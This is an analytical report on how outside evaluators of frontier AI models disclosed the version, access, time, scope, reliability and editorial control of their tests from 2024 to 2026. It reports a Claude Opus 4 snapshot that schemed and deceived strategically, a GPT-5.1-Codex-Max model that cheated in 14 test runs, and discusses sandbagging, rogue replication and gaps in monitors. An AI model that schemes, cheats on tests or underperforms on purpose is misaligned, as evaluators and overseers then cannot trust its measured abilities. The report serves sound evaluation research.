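# How external evaluators disclosed the limits of their tests of frontier AI models, 2024 to 2026

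## What external evaluator statements are and what a reader needs from them

An external evaluator is an organization that tests an AI model it did not build. Since 2023, a small number of these organizations, some private and some governmental, have tested frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) and published their findings. Many of these tests took place shortly before the developer released the model. An evaluator statement is any published account of such work, from a full report to a paragraph in one of the developer's own documents. Most readers cannot repeat the test because they have no access to the model before release and may never get the version the evaluator used. The conclusions they can draw from a result therefore depend on how much the statement discloses about the test conditions.

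### The evaluators and how they get access

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that has mostly measured what AI agents can do on a computer by themselves. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center and took its present name in December 2023. METR relies on donations and has taken no funding from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free model access. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. More specialized evaluators include SecureBio, which tests knowledge of virology, and the security firm Irregular.

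The two government bodies that matter most are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). UK AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has tested frontier models since November 2023. The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, to CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

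These bodies test models before release with the developer's permission. Such testing was still voluntary in Britain in August 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. CAISI works under agreements with developers and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. METR once described its pre-deployment work as informal piloting, without formal arrangements or access commitments (*Clarifying METR's auditing role*). Arrangements may become firmer in the United States, where the companies that signed a White House accord on AI agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

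OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the arrangement from the developer's side. Outside testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gives them early versions of the model and some of its own results, the testers apply their own methods, and OpenAI reviews what they want to publish. It offers to pay all of them, and some decline. In other cases, OpenAI asks outsiders to check its evidence rather than run their own tests. Before launching gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, OpenAI trained the model towards misuse to estimate the worst case. Few outside bodies have the infrastructure to repeat that, so METR and others reviewed the method and the results.

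The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds that few organisations can do this work rigorously and that the field has no technical standards for it. Evaluators design and write up their tests differently, which makes the results hard to compare. Their disclosures are easier to compare, because a reader can check whether each statement includes a given piece of information.

### Where the results appear

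Some evaluators publish their own reports and decide what to stress in them, subject to any review rights the developer holds. METR (2026), for instance, opened its post on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol with a note on who had to approve the text, then listed what OpenAI had supplied.

Some government reports cover a single model, but UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools two years of tests on more than 30 systems and labels no model or company. Its appendix discloses that some of the checkpoints (saved versions of a model) had different protections from the public release, and that UK AISI often lacked the means to train a model further for a test. Because a reader cannot tell which models these limits apply to, the report is very little help to someone deciding about one product, though it is good evidence about the direction of the whole field.

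Finally, a reader can look in the system card, the developer's own report on a model's capabilities, risks and protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, describes a set of pre-deployment evaluations. OpenAI includes summaries of outside tests in its cards, and some evaluators also publish a longer account. When they do not, the developer's summary may be all the public sees of the test.

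### What happens in a test

Developers save many versions of a model during development, called checkpoints, and the checkpoint an evaluator receives may differ from the released one. The released version normally has refusal training, filters and classifiers meant to prevent harmful use. These safeguards make it harder to test what the model can do, so developers sometimes give evaluators a version with reduced safeguards, which they call "helpful-only" or "railfree".

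Many models reason in writing before they answer. The unedited text of that reasoning is called the raw chain of thought, and ordinary users usually cannot see it. An evaluator who can read it is more likely to notice when a model is deliberately underperforming or has recognised that it is being tested.

To work on long tasks, a model needs a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The choice of scaffold can greatly change a model's score. On SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering problems, UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds from outside developers raised average success by almost 40% over the best model with only a basic scaffold. Building a good scaffold is part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Elicitation also includes rewording prompts, adjusting settings and sometimes extra training. AISI acknowledges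 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has a long way to go before it could claim results close to what a well-motivated user might achieve.

METR's most used measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, it was roughly 4 hours 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the same model's horizon at an 80% success rate was 27 minutes. A 50% horizon of nearly five hours therefore does not mean that the model reliably completes five-hour tasks.

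### What can stand behind one score

An evaluator might write "The model solved 40% of the tasks" after a model tried each of 50 tasks once and solved 20. A reader who sees only this statement will probably assume that the released product can do about 40% of this kind of work and cannot do the rest.

Suppose the reader then learns that the evaluator tested an early checkpoint. The 40% describes a model that the public will never use. Later training may have raised the figure, or additional safety training may have lowered it. Without at least a short retest of the final version, the reader cannot assume that the figure still applies. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models, and regards it as an open question how similar a proxy must be to the final model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues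 that tests of the final checkpoint alone miss dangers that arise while the developer is still using the model internally. Evaluators can therefore have good reason to test early, but the reader needs to know which version they tested.

Suppose instead that refusals counted as failures, and that 15 of the 30 failures were refusals. The model then solved 20 of the 35 tasks it attempted, or 57%. If it could have solved every task it refused, its true ability on the set would be 35 out of 50, or 70%. The reader knows only that its ability lies between 40% and 70%. The 40% is still a fair measure of how much help an ordinary user would get while the safeguards hold.

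A score from three days of testing is a minimum, because three days leaves little time to find out whether a failure came from the model or from a poor prompt. "Solved 40%" should therefore read "solved at least 40%, with this much effort". UK AISI sorts its own tests into tiers. Light automated testing takes a few days, and the institute has low confidence that it shows a model's most advanced capabilities. Tests with manual elicitation take one to two weeks, and the deepest tests take several weeks.

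Leaving out a whole domain causes a different problem. Suppose the evaluator had planned 60 tasks but dropped the ten on biology. A reader worried about biological weapons would learn nothing about that risk, even though including the ten tasks could only have put the overall score between 33% and 50%. Even within cybersecurity, UK AISI found that performance differs greatly between areas, and that a low result in one area doesn't show how much a model would help in another.

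Chance also affects scores. UK AISI estimates the standard error of a score by dividing the standard deviation of the task results by the square root of the number of tasks. If a model succeeds on 20 of 50 tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error is about seven percentage points and the 95% interval runs from roughly 26% to 54%, without accounting for any of the other problems. If the developer could delete sentences from the evaluator's statement, the absence of a warning is weaker evidence that there was nothing to warn about.

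Refusals and short testing push the measured score below what the model can do, and testing an early checkpoint often does too. A reader who learns of these limits may have to discount a low score, which is the kind a developer would cite as a reason to release, but can mostly still rely on a high one. However, an evaluator will overestimate the model by tuning the prompts on the same tasks that make up the final test, or by giving credit when the model exploits a bug in the test.

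### The six items

Each of these discoveries concerns one of six items: model version, access, time, scope, reliability of results, and control of the text. This report marks each item in every statement as named, vague or absent. The table defines "named" and "vague". An item is absent if it does not appear in the statement.

| Item | Named | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Identifies the checkpoint by label or date, or says that it was the final or released one | "An early version", "a pre-release model" |
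| Access | Lists what the evaluator could use, such as a reduced-safeguard version or the raw chain of thought | "Access to the model", "deep access" |
| Time | Gives a duration or dates: "three weeks" | "A limited period" |
| Scope | Names the domains or test sets, so that a reader can tell what lay outside them | "A range of safety tests" |
| Reliability of results | Gives a specific reason why the result could be wrong, or a margin of error | "Interpret with caution" |
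| Control of the text | Says who could review, cut or block the text before publication | "In collaboration with the developer" |

The mark depends only on the text of the statement, including its footnotes and appendices. Information that a developer provides in another document does not change the mark. If a statement describes one part of an item exactly and omits another, only the first part counts as named.

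A mark of "named" means that the evaluator disclosed a limit, not that the test was good. An evaluator who reports having had three days gets the mark for time, even though the test was short. METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol discloses OpenAI's right of approval, so readers know that METR did not make the final decision on publication.

### Which statements, and how many there are

This report compares statements about frontier models published between 2024 and 2026. Most describe pre-deployment evaluations, but a few later arrangements are included for contrast. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers several companies and more than one model. In November 2026 OpenAI began to admit evaluators for longer stays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside the company for four months, with the right to explain publicly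 the conditions and limits of their work.

The list in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* is the best single guide to the size of the record. It held 15 evaluation reports in November 2026. METR marks 12 of them "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". One partnership report dates from 2023, so 14 date from 2024 or later, 11 done with a developer and three without.

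Every partnership report on the list concerns a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three independent reports cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, so the list has no report on a model from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The number of reports rose from three in 2024 to nine in 2025, then fell to two in 2026, when METR was shifting its attention from individual models to the companies that develop them. METR's *Updates* page shows four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that year and two three-week exercises in which staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

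Public statements also cover only part of the testing. CAISI's 40-odd evaluations include some of unreleased models, and UK AISI's trends report doesn't name the 30-odd systems it covers. The disclosures can therefore show patterns only among tests that someone chose, or was free, to write up. Even METR's list is an incomplete record of its work, since METR says there is more about these tests in the developers' system cards.

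## Which version of the model was tested

### Five models under colour labels

UK AISI's first test results, published in May 2024 as *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, cover five large language models that major developers had already released to the public. The report identifies the models only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that outsiders did not know which models these were or whether the institute had their latest versions.

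Like UK AISI's later trends report, the post is still useful evidence about the field as a whole. It covers the field as of April 2024, when the tests took place, according to UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report*. The strongest models solved more than half of 83 hacking challenges aimed at high-school students but struggled with 12 aimed at university students. Most models answered over 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. All the models that UK AISI tested for safeguards were highly vulnerable to basic attacks, though it shows these results for only four of the five models and gives none for Yellow. Anonymity takes little away from this last finding, because it applies to whichever of the five a reader uses, except possibly Yellow.

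The labels stay the same across tests, so readers can also build a profile of each model. Green completed fewer than 10% of the short software tasks, while Purple and Blue completed 20% to 40%. Green scored slightly below the human experts in science. Without any attack, it complied with up to 28% of the harmful questions in UK AISI's private set. Only Green's developer could act on these results, because UK AISI sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model.

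Withholding model names is a bigger problem when an evaluator draws a general conclusion from a few models. UK AISI concluded that no current model could handle long software tasks, some of which would take a human expert up to 20 hours, but it had tried those tasks only on Purple and Blue. The conclusion is reasonable if those were the two best models at the time. UK AISI did write that it concentrated on the most capable models for some problems, but outsiders can't confirm that Purple and Blue were the best without knowing which models they were.

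This post is vague about which model versions were tested, describing them only as "already released". UK AISI stated that it tested safeguards using only standard queries through the developers' public interfaces, but did not describe its access for the other tests. It disclosed the scope of its tests but gave no information about time. On reliability, it warned that the public challenges might have been in the models' training data and published a measure of how often its automated grader disagreed with human graders. It also stated that research directors and government experts scrutinise the work, but not whether the developers had any rights over the text.

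### The joint report on o1

Seven months later, the British institute and its American counterpart did name the model they tested, OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Their report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) is unusually open about method. The institutes compared o1 with four older models and gave an identifier for each, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" for GPT-4o, that would let another researcher call up exactly the same model. They gave no such identifier for o1.

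The institutes' descriptions of o1 are not quite consistent either. The disclaimer calls it a "pre-deployment version" and the list of limitations calls it an "early version", but the methods chapter calls it "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024", which literally means the public release. It is much more likely that the institutes tested an earlier version, because they also write that they had access before the release and that their version lacked some of the mitigations planned for the public one. NIST's announcement, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives less detail and introduces the model as OpenAI's latest, released on 5 December.

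OpenAI could have identified which version of o1 the institutes tested, since it had names for at least two, a near-final checkpoint and the release of 5 December. But its *o1 System Card* (2024) describes the model they tested only as "a version of the o1 model" and omits their results. OpenAI's own benchmark results had a similar problem. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that some of them did not come from the release version. OpenAI's later *o3-mini System Card* briefly identifies the versions tested, listing two checkpoints, near-final and launched, and assigning each result to one of them. OpenAI judged that the conclusions from the near-final version were still valid for the final one.

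The version of o1 that US AISI and UK AISI received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. In an agent test, the scaffold turns the model's text into commands that a computer can run, so a badly formatted reply can waste a step even when the idea behind it is right. The institutes ran trial tasks, read through the results, adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. They then ran the full set of tests, found that some problems remained, made further changes and ran everything again. They warn that a version better suited to tool use might score higher on many of the tests, and they make no claims about other versions of o1.

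The main scores were for cybersecurity, software and reasoning. In the cybersecurity tests, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

| Test | Evaluator | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (Cybench) | US AISI | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks for a technical person without security skills | UK AISI | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks for someone with one to three years in security | UK AISI | 46% or 36% | 46% |
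| Improving machine-learning models (MLAgentBench), average score | US AISI | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering, success per attempt | UK AISI | 50% | 67% |
| Machine learning, success per attempt | UK AISI | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning, success per attempt | UK AISI | 57% | 58% |

The third row has two figures for o1 because the report gives 46% in its summary and 36% in its detailed results. A model either passed or failed each of the 13 tasks at this level, so six passes give 46%, but no number of passes gives 36% (four give 31% and five give 38%). The 36% figure also appears as o1's score on one part of the tests, the discovery of vulnerabilities, so somebody probably copied the wrong number.

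o1 came out clearly ahead only on Cybench, and even there its lead was four challenges out of 40, with a standard error of about eight percentage points on each model's score. On most of the rest it matched or trailed models that had been on sale for weeks or months. Some of the detailed results look like the work of the tool-calling faults. One group of tasks asks the model to work with external tools, some of which are broken. o1 succeeded in 24% of its attempts, against 73% for o1-preview, its own predecessor. It is hard to believe that OpenAI's newer model understood these tasks so much less well. Then again, o1 beat every comparison model on a set of assistant questions that involve browsing the web, so the faults did not spoil everything that needed tools. The institutes do not say how much of any gap they put down to the faults. If OpenAI fixed them before the release, UK AISI's software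 score is too low for the product that people bought. If it didn't, the score may be about right.

In biology, US AISI tested o1 on five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical laboratory knowledge. The model did worse than human experts on four sets and about as well on the fifth, which tests reading tables. When given programming tools, it came close to the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI also tested biology, but says it is "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time".

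In their disclaimer, the institutes call their results preliminary and partial, and say they should not be taken as an indication that a system "is safe or appropriate for release". They also say the comparisons between models are for scientific interpretation only and are not a reliable ranking. UK AISI adds that it had too little time to estimate the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities. The results are therefore evidence only that some version of o1 could do at least this much in late 2024.

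The institutes describe the model version only vaguely. They disclose that some mitigations were missing, but not which ones, or whether they could read the model's reasoning. They describe their testing time only as "a limited period of access". They give more detail about scope, including the kinds of cyber skill that nobody tested, and about reliability, with standard errors and an account of the faults. They shared their first findings with OpenAI before the release, but do not say whether OpenAI could change what they wrote.

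### An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

The missing identifier for o1 matters because checkpoints of the same model can differ a lot. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is one example. It is also a rare case in which an outside evaluator later ran the same tests on the released version and published the comparison.

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test "an early snapshot" for sabotage and deception, and the system card quotes Apollo's summary. Apollo found that the snapshot deceived strategically more than any other frontier model it had studied and was much more inclined to scheme. Apollo didn't think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy it inside or outside the company.

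Anthropic released a later version of Claude Opus 4. It accepted that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen in the early snapshot, and it attributed most of them to the snapshot being far too willing to follow harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. Most of Apollo's tests use a system prompt that tells the model to pursue some goal no matter what, so an overly obedient model would do badly on them. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It doubts that this was the only cause, and it made several changes to the training.

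Anthropic disclosed that, at the time of release, it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It believed that the final model's behaviour was "roughly in line with other deployed models", based on similar scenarios in its own automated audits. Apollo's finding therefore covered only the early snapshot, and the reassurance about the released model came from the developer.

In June 2025, Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compared the early snapshot and the released model on the same seven tasks under two conditions. In one, Apollo told the model that nothing mattered except its goal. In the other, Apollo gave the model a goal without that emphasis, or in one task no goal at all. Under the milder instructions, the released model schemed about half as often as the early snapshot, and the two 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Under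 the strong instructions, the two versions did not differ significantly, with the released model doing better on four tasks and worse on three.

This supports about half of Anthropic's account. The later training does seem to have made the model much less likely to scheme without encouragement. But it had no measurable effect under strongly worded instructions, where a fix for excessive obedience should have been most visible. Even the reduced rate of scheming was higher than that of every Claude Sonnet model Apollo tested, which is hard to reconcile with the description "roughly in line".

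Apollo was also no longer sure whether its advice had been right or too cautious. When it gave the advice, it did not know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or which protections would surround the released model. It wrote that people had sometimes misunderstood the advice after the system card came out. In hindsight, it would have recommended finding the cause of the scheming and doing more safety training before any deployment. Anthropic could have followed that recommendation, which concerned a checkpoint, and still released the model.

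The statement in the system card is rated vague on model version and absent on access and time. Scope is named as sabotage and deception, with references to the two papers whose methods Apollo largely followed. Reliability is also rated named, because Anthropic gives specific reasons for doubt, including the extreme prompts and the obviously invented company names in the scenarios. Control of the text is rated absent because Anthropic doesn't say who chose or approved the quoted summary. Apollo improves on two items in its later post, where it specifies the released version and discloses that it published the comparison with Anthropic's permission.

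External evaluators commonly test early checkpoints, as METR did for GPT-4.5. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* briefly summarizes 16 evaluations from August 2024 to July 2026. Six of the summaries describe the tested model as a snapshot or checkpoint, in terms ranging from "early snapshot" to "representative final checkpoint", but none of them dates it. The other ten give only the model's name. "Representative" is more informative than "early", but the summary doesn't give the basis for judging the tested version similar to the released one.

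### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In a rarer case, UK AISI itself tested two checkpoints of one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model has strong cyber skills, and Anthropic first offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. UK AISI tested the model before that release and then received a newer checkpoint. It published the results in May 2026 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

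Some of those results come from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. UK AISI had two at the time. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had succeeded in 3 of 10, according to UK AISI's first post on Mythos in April. On "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, the newer checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can be enough for a notable jump in capability.

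Ten attempts per checkpoint are weak evidence for that. Together, the two checkpoints succeeded in nine of 20 attempts at "The Last Ones". If they were equally good and chance alone decided which nine attempts succeeded, the newer checkpoint would get six or more of the successes about 18% of the time. A gap at least this large in either direction would appear 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Researchers usually want that figure to be under 5% before they call a difference real. Against 3 out of 10, the newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes to meet that threshold, because eight would give a figure of 7%.

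One checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%. The other succeeded in six of ten, which is compatible with a rate from 26% to 88%. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, UK AISI would have needed between 40 and 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The newer checkpoint completed the "Cooling Tower" range three times. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that all other models scored 0 out of 10. If two models were equally good, a gap of three successes to none, in either direction, would occur 21% of the time. A model that could complete the range on one try in four would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time, so the earlier failures don't prove that those models can't complete it. The three successes do prove that the newer checkpoint can,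 regardless of how other models scored.

Combining the results from both ranges, while still comparing the checkpoints separately on each, strengthens the evidence. It lowers the probability to about 7%, provided that UK AISI ran both checkpoints under the same conditions. The newer checkpoint is probably better, but any estimate of how much better is close to guesswork. The headline figures suggest that the success rate doubled within weeks, but they come without a margin of error.

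Most of the post concerns a different measure, the time horizon for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. UK AISI explicitly attributes the range results to the newer checkpoint, but in this part it writes only "Mythos Preview", so a reader cannot be sure which version produced the figures. In November 2025 UK AISI had estimated that the time horizon doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored well above either trend. UK AISI acknowledges that it is running short of tasks hard enough to measure such models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. UK AISI also limited how much text the model could process on each task, so the results understate its ability.

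The published evaluation identifies the model only as "a newer checkpoint". It says that UK AISI "received access", but doesn't mention safeguards or the model's reasoning. It describes the scope of the tests, including the fact that the cyber ranges are small, undefended networks which the attacker has already entered. For the time horizons, it gives uncertainty ranges and lists several sources of error. It doesn't state how long the testing lasted or who controlled the published text.

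The two checkpoints soon caused confusion. Sceptics said that Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview on many cyber tests. Epoch AI traced part of the dispute to people talking about different versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an "early" internal checkpoint, while others had the "April" version, which Anthropic gave to the Glasswing participants on 7 April. The sceptics had the early checkpoint in mind, and they were right that it was very close to GPT-5.5. UK AISI's counts fit this, since both models succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at "The Last Ones". Epoch adds that many of the tests first used to compare the two models were too easy to show a difference, because both scored near the maximum.

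Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. It put the April version roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The 90% intervals, 3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months, overlap, so the April version's lead over GPT-5.5 could be smaller than these estimates suggest. Epoch also identifies UK AISI's newer checkpoint as the April version, which UK AISI did not do in its own post. Epoch had to leave the "Cooling Tower" result out of its index because UK AISI had published how many attempts succeeded but not how far the average attempt got.

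## What access the evaluators had

Two evaluators can test the same checkpoint and learn very different things about it, because one may see only the model's answers while the other can also read its reasoning, switch off its filters or train it further.

### Three levels of access

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make the term more concrete. Each level covers what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has. The last column of the table draws on the paper's account of the individual tools.

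| Level | What the evaluator can see and do | False results it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts to several checkpoints and to a reduced-safeguard version, switch filters on or off, read the raw chain of thought, and see the system prompt, an outline of the training topics and the developer's assertions about its own tests | Mistaking a refusal for inability; overlooking underperformance that the model reasons about openly |
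| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model, change how it picks its words, see the probability of each word and the filters' responses, and read how the developer ran its own tests | Missing abilities that surface only after some training; chance errors in either direction |
| AL3 | Also look inside the model, inspect the filters directly, and read the developer's full test reports and details of the training data | Missing underperformance that leaves no trace in the text; taking a flawed internal result at face value |

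An AL1 evaluator can only send prompts and read the responses, but can do so with the safeguards off. In the earlier example, where a model solved 20 of 50 tasks and refused 15, the evaluator could give the 15 refused tasks to a version with reduced safeguards and replace the range of 40% to 70% with a single figure. But nobody can try every possible prompt, so the evaluator may miss one that brings out a dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues note that this kind of testing has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

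At AL2, the evaluator can fine-tune the model, or give it a short extra round of training. This can bring out abilities that prompts do not, so it gives a better estimate of the worst case. The evaluator also sees log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible word. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly, an evaluator who asks ten times will usually get between one and six correct answers, and could easily conclude either that the model knows the answer or that it doesn't. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can see the 30% directly. They help less with long tasks, where success depends on thousands of words and many separate steps.

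An AL3 evaluator can examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. This matters most if the model underperforms on purpose and nothing it writes reveals it. Charnock and colleagues reported that examining these numbers had proved useful on models anyone can download, but that no external evaluator had tried it on a closed model.

Most of these tools help prevent false negatives, where the evaluator misses a danger. Avoiding false positives, where the evaluator overestimates a danger, depends more on information and time. An evaluator who doesn't know which tools the finished product will have may give the model too many and wrongly attribute the result to the product. AL1 guards against this by requiring the developer to disclose the system prompt and the permitted tools. With more time, the evaluator can try to reproduce a surprising result before reporting it.

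These levels are targets, and it is unclear whether any evaluator has received all the access that one of them includes. Charnock and colleagues call AL2 the current state of the art, but they assembled it from arrangements that different outsiders had at different times. They also relied on public information, so private arrangements may go further. Even AL1 is demanding. They describe its access time as "minimal", but in their table they set it at 20 business days or more, and they found no developer that had given outsiders longer.

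### Guesswork about Claude 3.5 Sonnet

When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that UK AISI had tested "a near-final model" and shared the results with US AISI. Anthropic did not explain what UK AISI could do with the model. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded that UK AISI seemed to have had only "maximally shallow access".

The critic thought Anthropic had given evaluators only shallow access, reasoning that the company would have mentioned deeper access if it had given any, and noting that its model card described the techniques for getting answers without refusals as "internal". Google DeepMind, by contrast, had disclosed that its outside testers could turn its safety filters down or off. The critic worried that an evaluator with shallow access could miss dangerous abilities that users would later find, since users have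 much more time and would benefit from better techniques discovered later.

The conclusion is plausible, but neither reason proves it. Anthropic may not have thought the access worth describing. A year later, it published Apollo Research's findings on Claude Opus 4 without describing Apollo's access either. And "internal" may only mean that Anthropic's own staff developed the techniques, in which case Anthropic could still have lent UK AISI a model that refused less. UK AISI could have clarified what access it had, but its list of posts has no entry on this test. The list's first entry on a named Anthropic model, from November 2024, is about the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

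If the critic was right, UK AISI had less access than AL1 provides, which includes a version of the model with reduced safeguards. A low score would then have been weak evidence that the model was harmless, but the passage the critic quotes contains no score to discount. It is vague about the model version and omits the other five items.

### OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming work, left readers with much less to guess. METR assessed whether this model, or any OpenAI might develop in the following six months, could make AI researchers more than ten times faster. It also considered "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires and defends the resources it needs to run independently of humans. METR judged both unlikely. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95%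 interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

An appendix lists what METR received and when. It got an early checkpoint on 4 November and a version with visible reasoning the next day. On 7 November it received a second checkpoint, also with visible reasoning, and on 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat that one as final. On 12 November OpenAI said that a bug might have affected the checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR did so, and the report's results date from after this warning unless the report clearly attributes them to the early checkpoint. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of the report on 14 November.

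METR used the visible reasoning in 81 transcripts to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Thirty transcripts came from scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, leak information or let someone die, and the model did none of these things. Another 20 came from tests about subversion, and the remaining 31 came from RE-Bench, METR's tests of AI research skill. METR staff read the first 30 and ran an automated monitor over the other 51. The monitor flagged seven, and staff found that all seven were false alarms.

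This is thin evidence about the main score. Only the RE-Bench transcripts show the model working on the kind of task that METR used to measure the time horizon, and 11 of those came from the early checkpoint, leaving 20 from the later one. Finding no sandbagging in 20 runs is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a model that sandbags in one run out of seven. The monitor had also missed about a fifth of the artificial examples in an earlier trial. METR acknowledges that the sample was very limited and draws no confident conclusions from it.

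None of the 81 transcripts came from HCAST, the largest group of tasks in the main evaluation. METR does not explain why, but it discloses that the service with visible reasoning lacked "zero data retention", so OpenAI could store what METR sent. An evaluator might well avoid sending unpublished tasks to such a service.

METR also sent OpenAI a list of questions about things METR could not test. OpenAI answered the most critical ones within five days, and METR published a summary of the answers beside the assumptions they support. Under the summary, METR wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements". It assumed they were true for the assessment.

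| What OpenAI assured METR | What rests on it | METR's own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The score reflects the model's real ability, and its visible reasoning is informative | The 81 transcripts |
| The measured abilities fit the growth in training compute, and the reasoning is no harder to monitor than METR would assume | The model is not unexpectedly good at sandbagging or tampering | Experience with earlier models |
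| It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | The time horizon is not far too low | Trials of two other scaffolds, which both seemed to do worse |
| It did not rely on the model for critical safety work or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight | The model has no unexpectedly easy chance to sabotage safety or security at OpenAI | The model's unreliability on long tasks |
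| Confidential information about METR's forecast | The ceiling of 20 hours for the time horizon over the next six months | A projection of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 |

The first assurance matters most because METR needs it to interpret its evidence. If OpenAI had trained the model to keep misaligned thoughts out of its reasoning, 81 clean transcripts would show very little. In METR's summary, the assurance about monitoring oddly refers to the reasoning of GPT-5, an earlier model, rather than that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

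The forecast also depends on information from OpenAI. METR extended the past trend, took a pessimistic value from the range of outcomes, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using a similarly capable model internally 60 days earlier. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes. METR then settled on a ceiling of 20 hours and wrote that confidential information from OpenAI had made it more confident in that figure. Readers can follow the calculation up to 13 hours 25 minutes but cannot fully check the choice of 20 hours.

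The measured score doesn't depend on the assurances in the same way, because the model completed those tasks and so can do at least that much. METR's conclusion that the risk is low, however, requires that the model not be much more capable than it appeared. METR tested this in ways that needed no help from OpenAI. It had found 14 runs in which the model cheated and had counted them as failures. Counting them as successes raised the time horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes, and leaving out seven faulty tasks instead raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Both changes together raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR considers even this "far from concerning", although the top of the interval is not far below the 20-hour ceiling.

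METR had part of the access included in AL1, one of the proposed levels. It had the checkpoints and the visible reasoning, and OpenAI's assurances closely match the "assertions" about internal tests that AL1 includes. METR does not mention a version of the model with reduced safeguards, and it had two weeks instead of the four in AL1.

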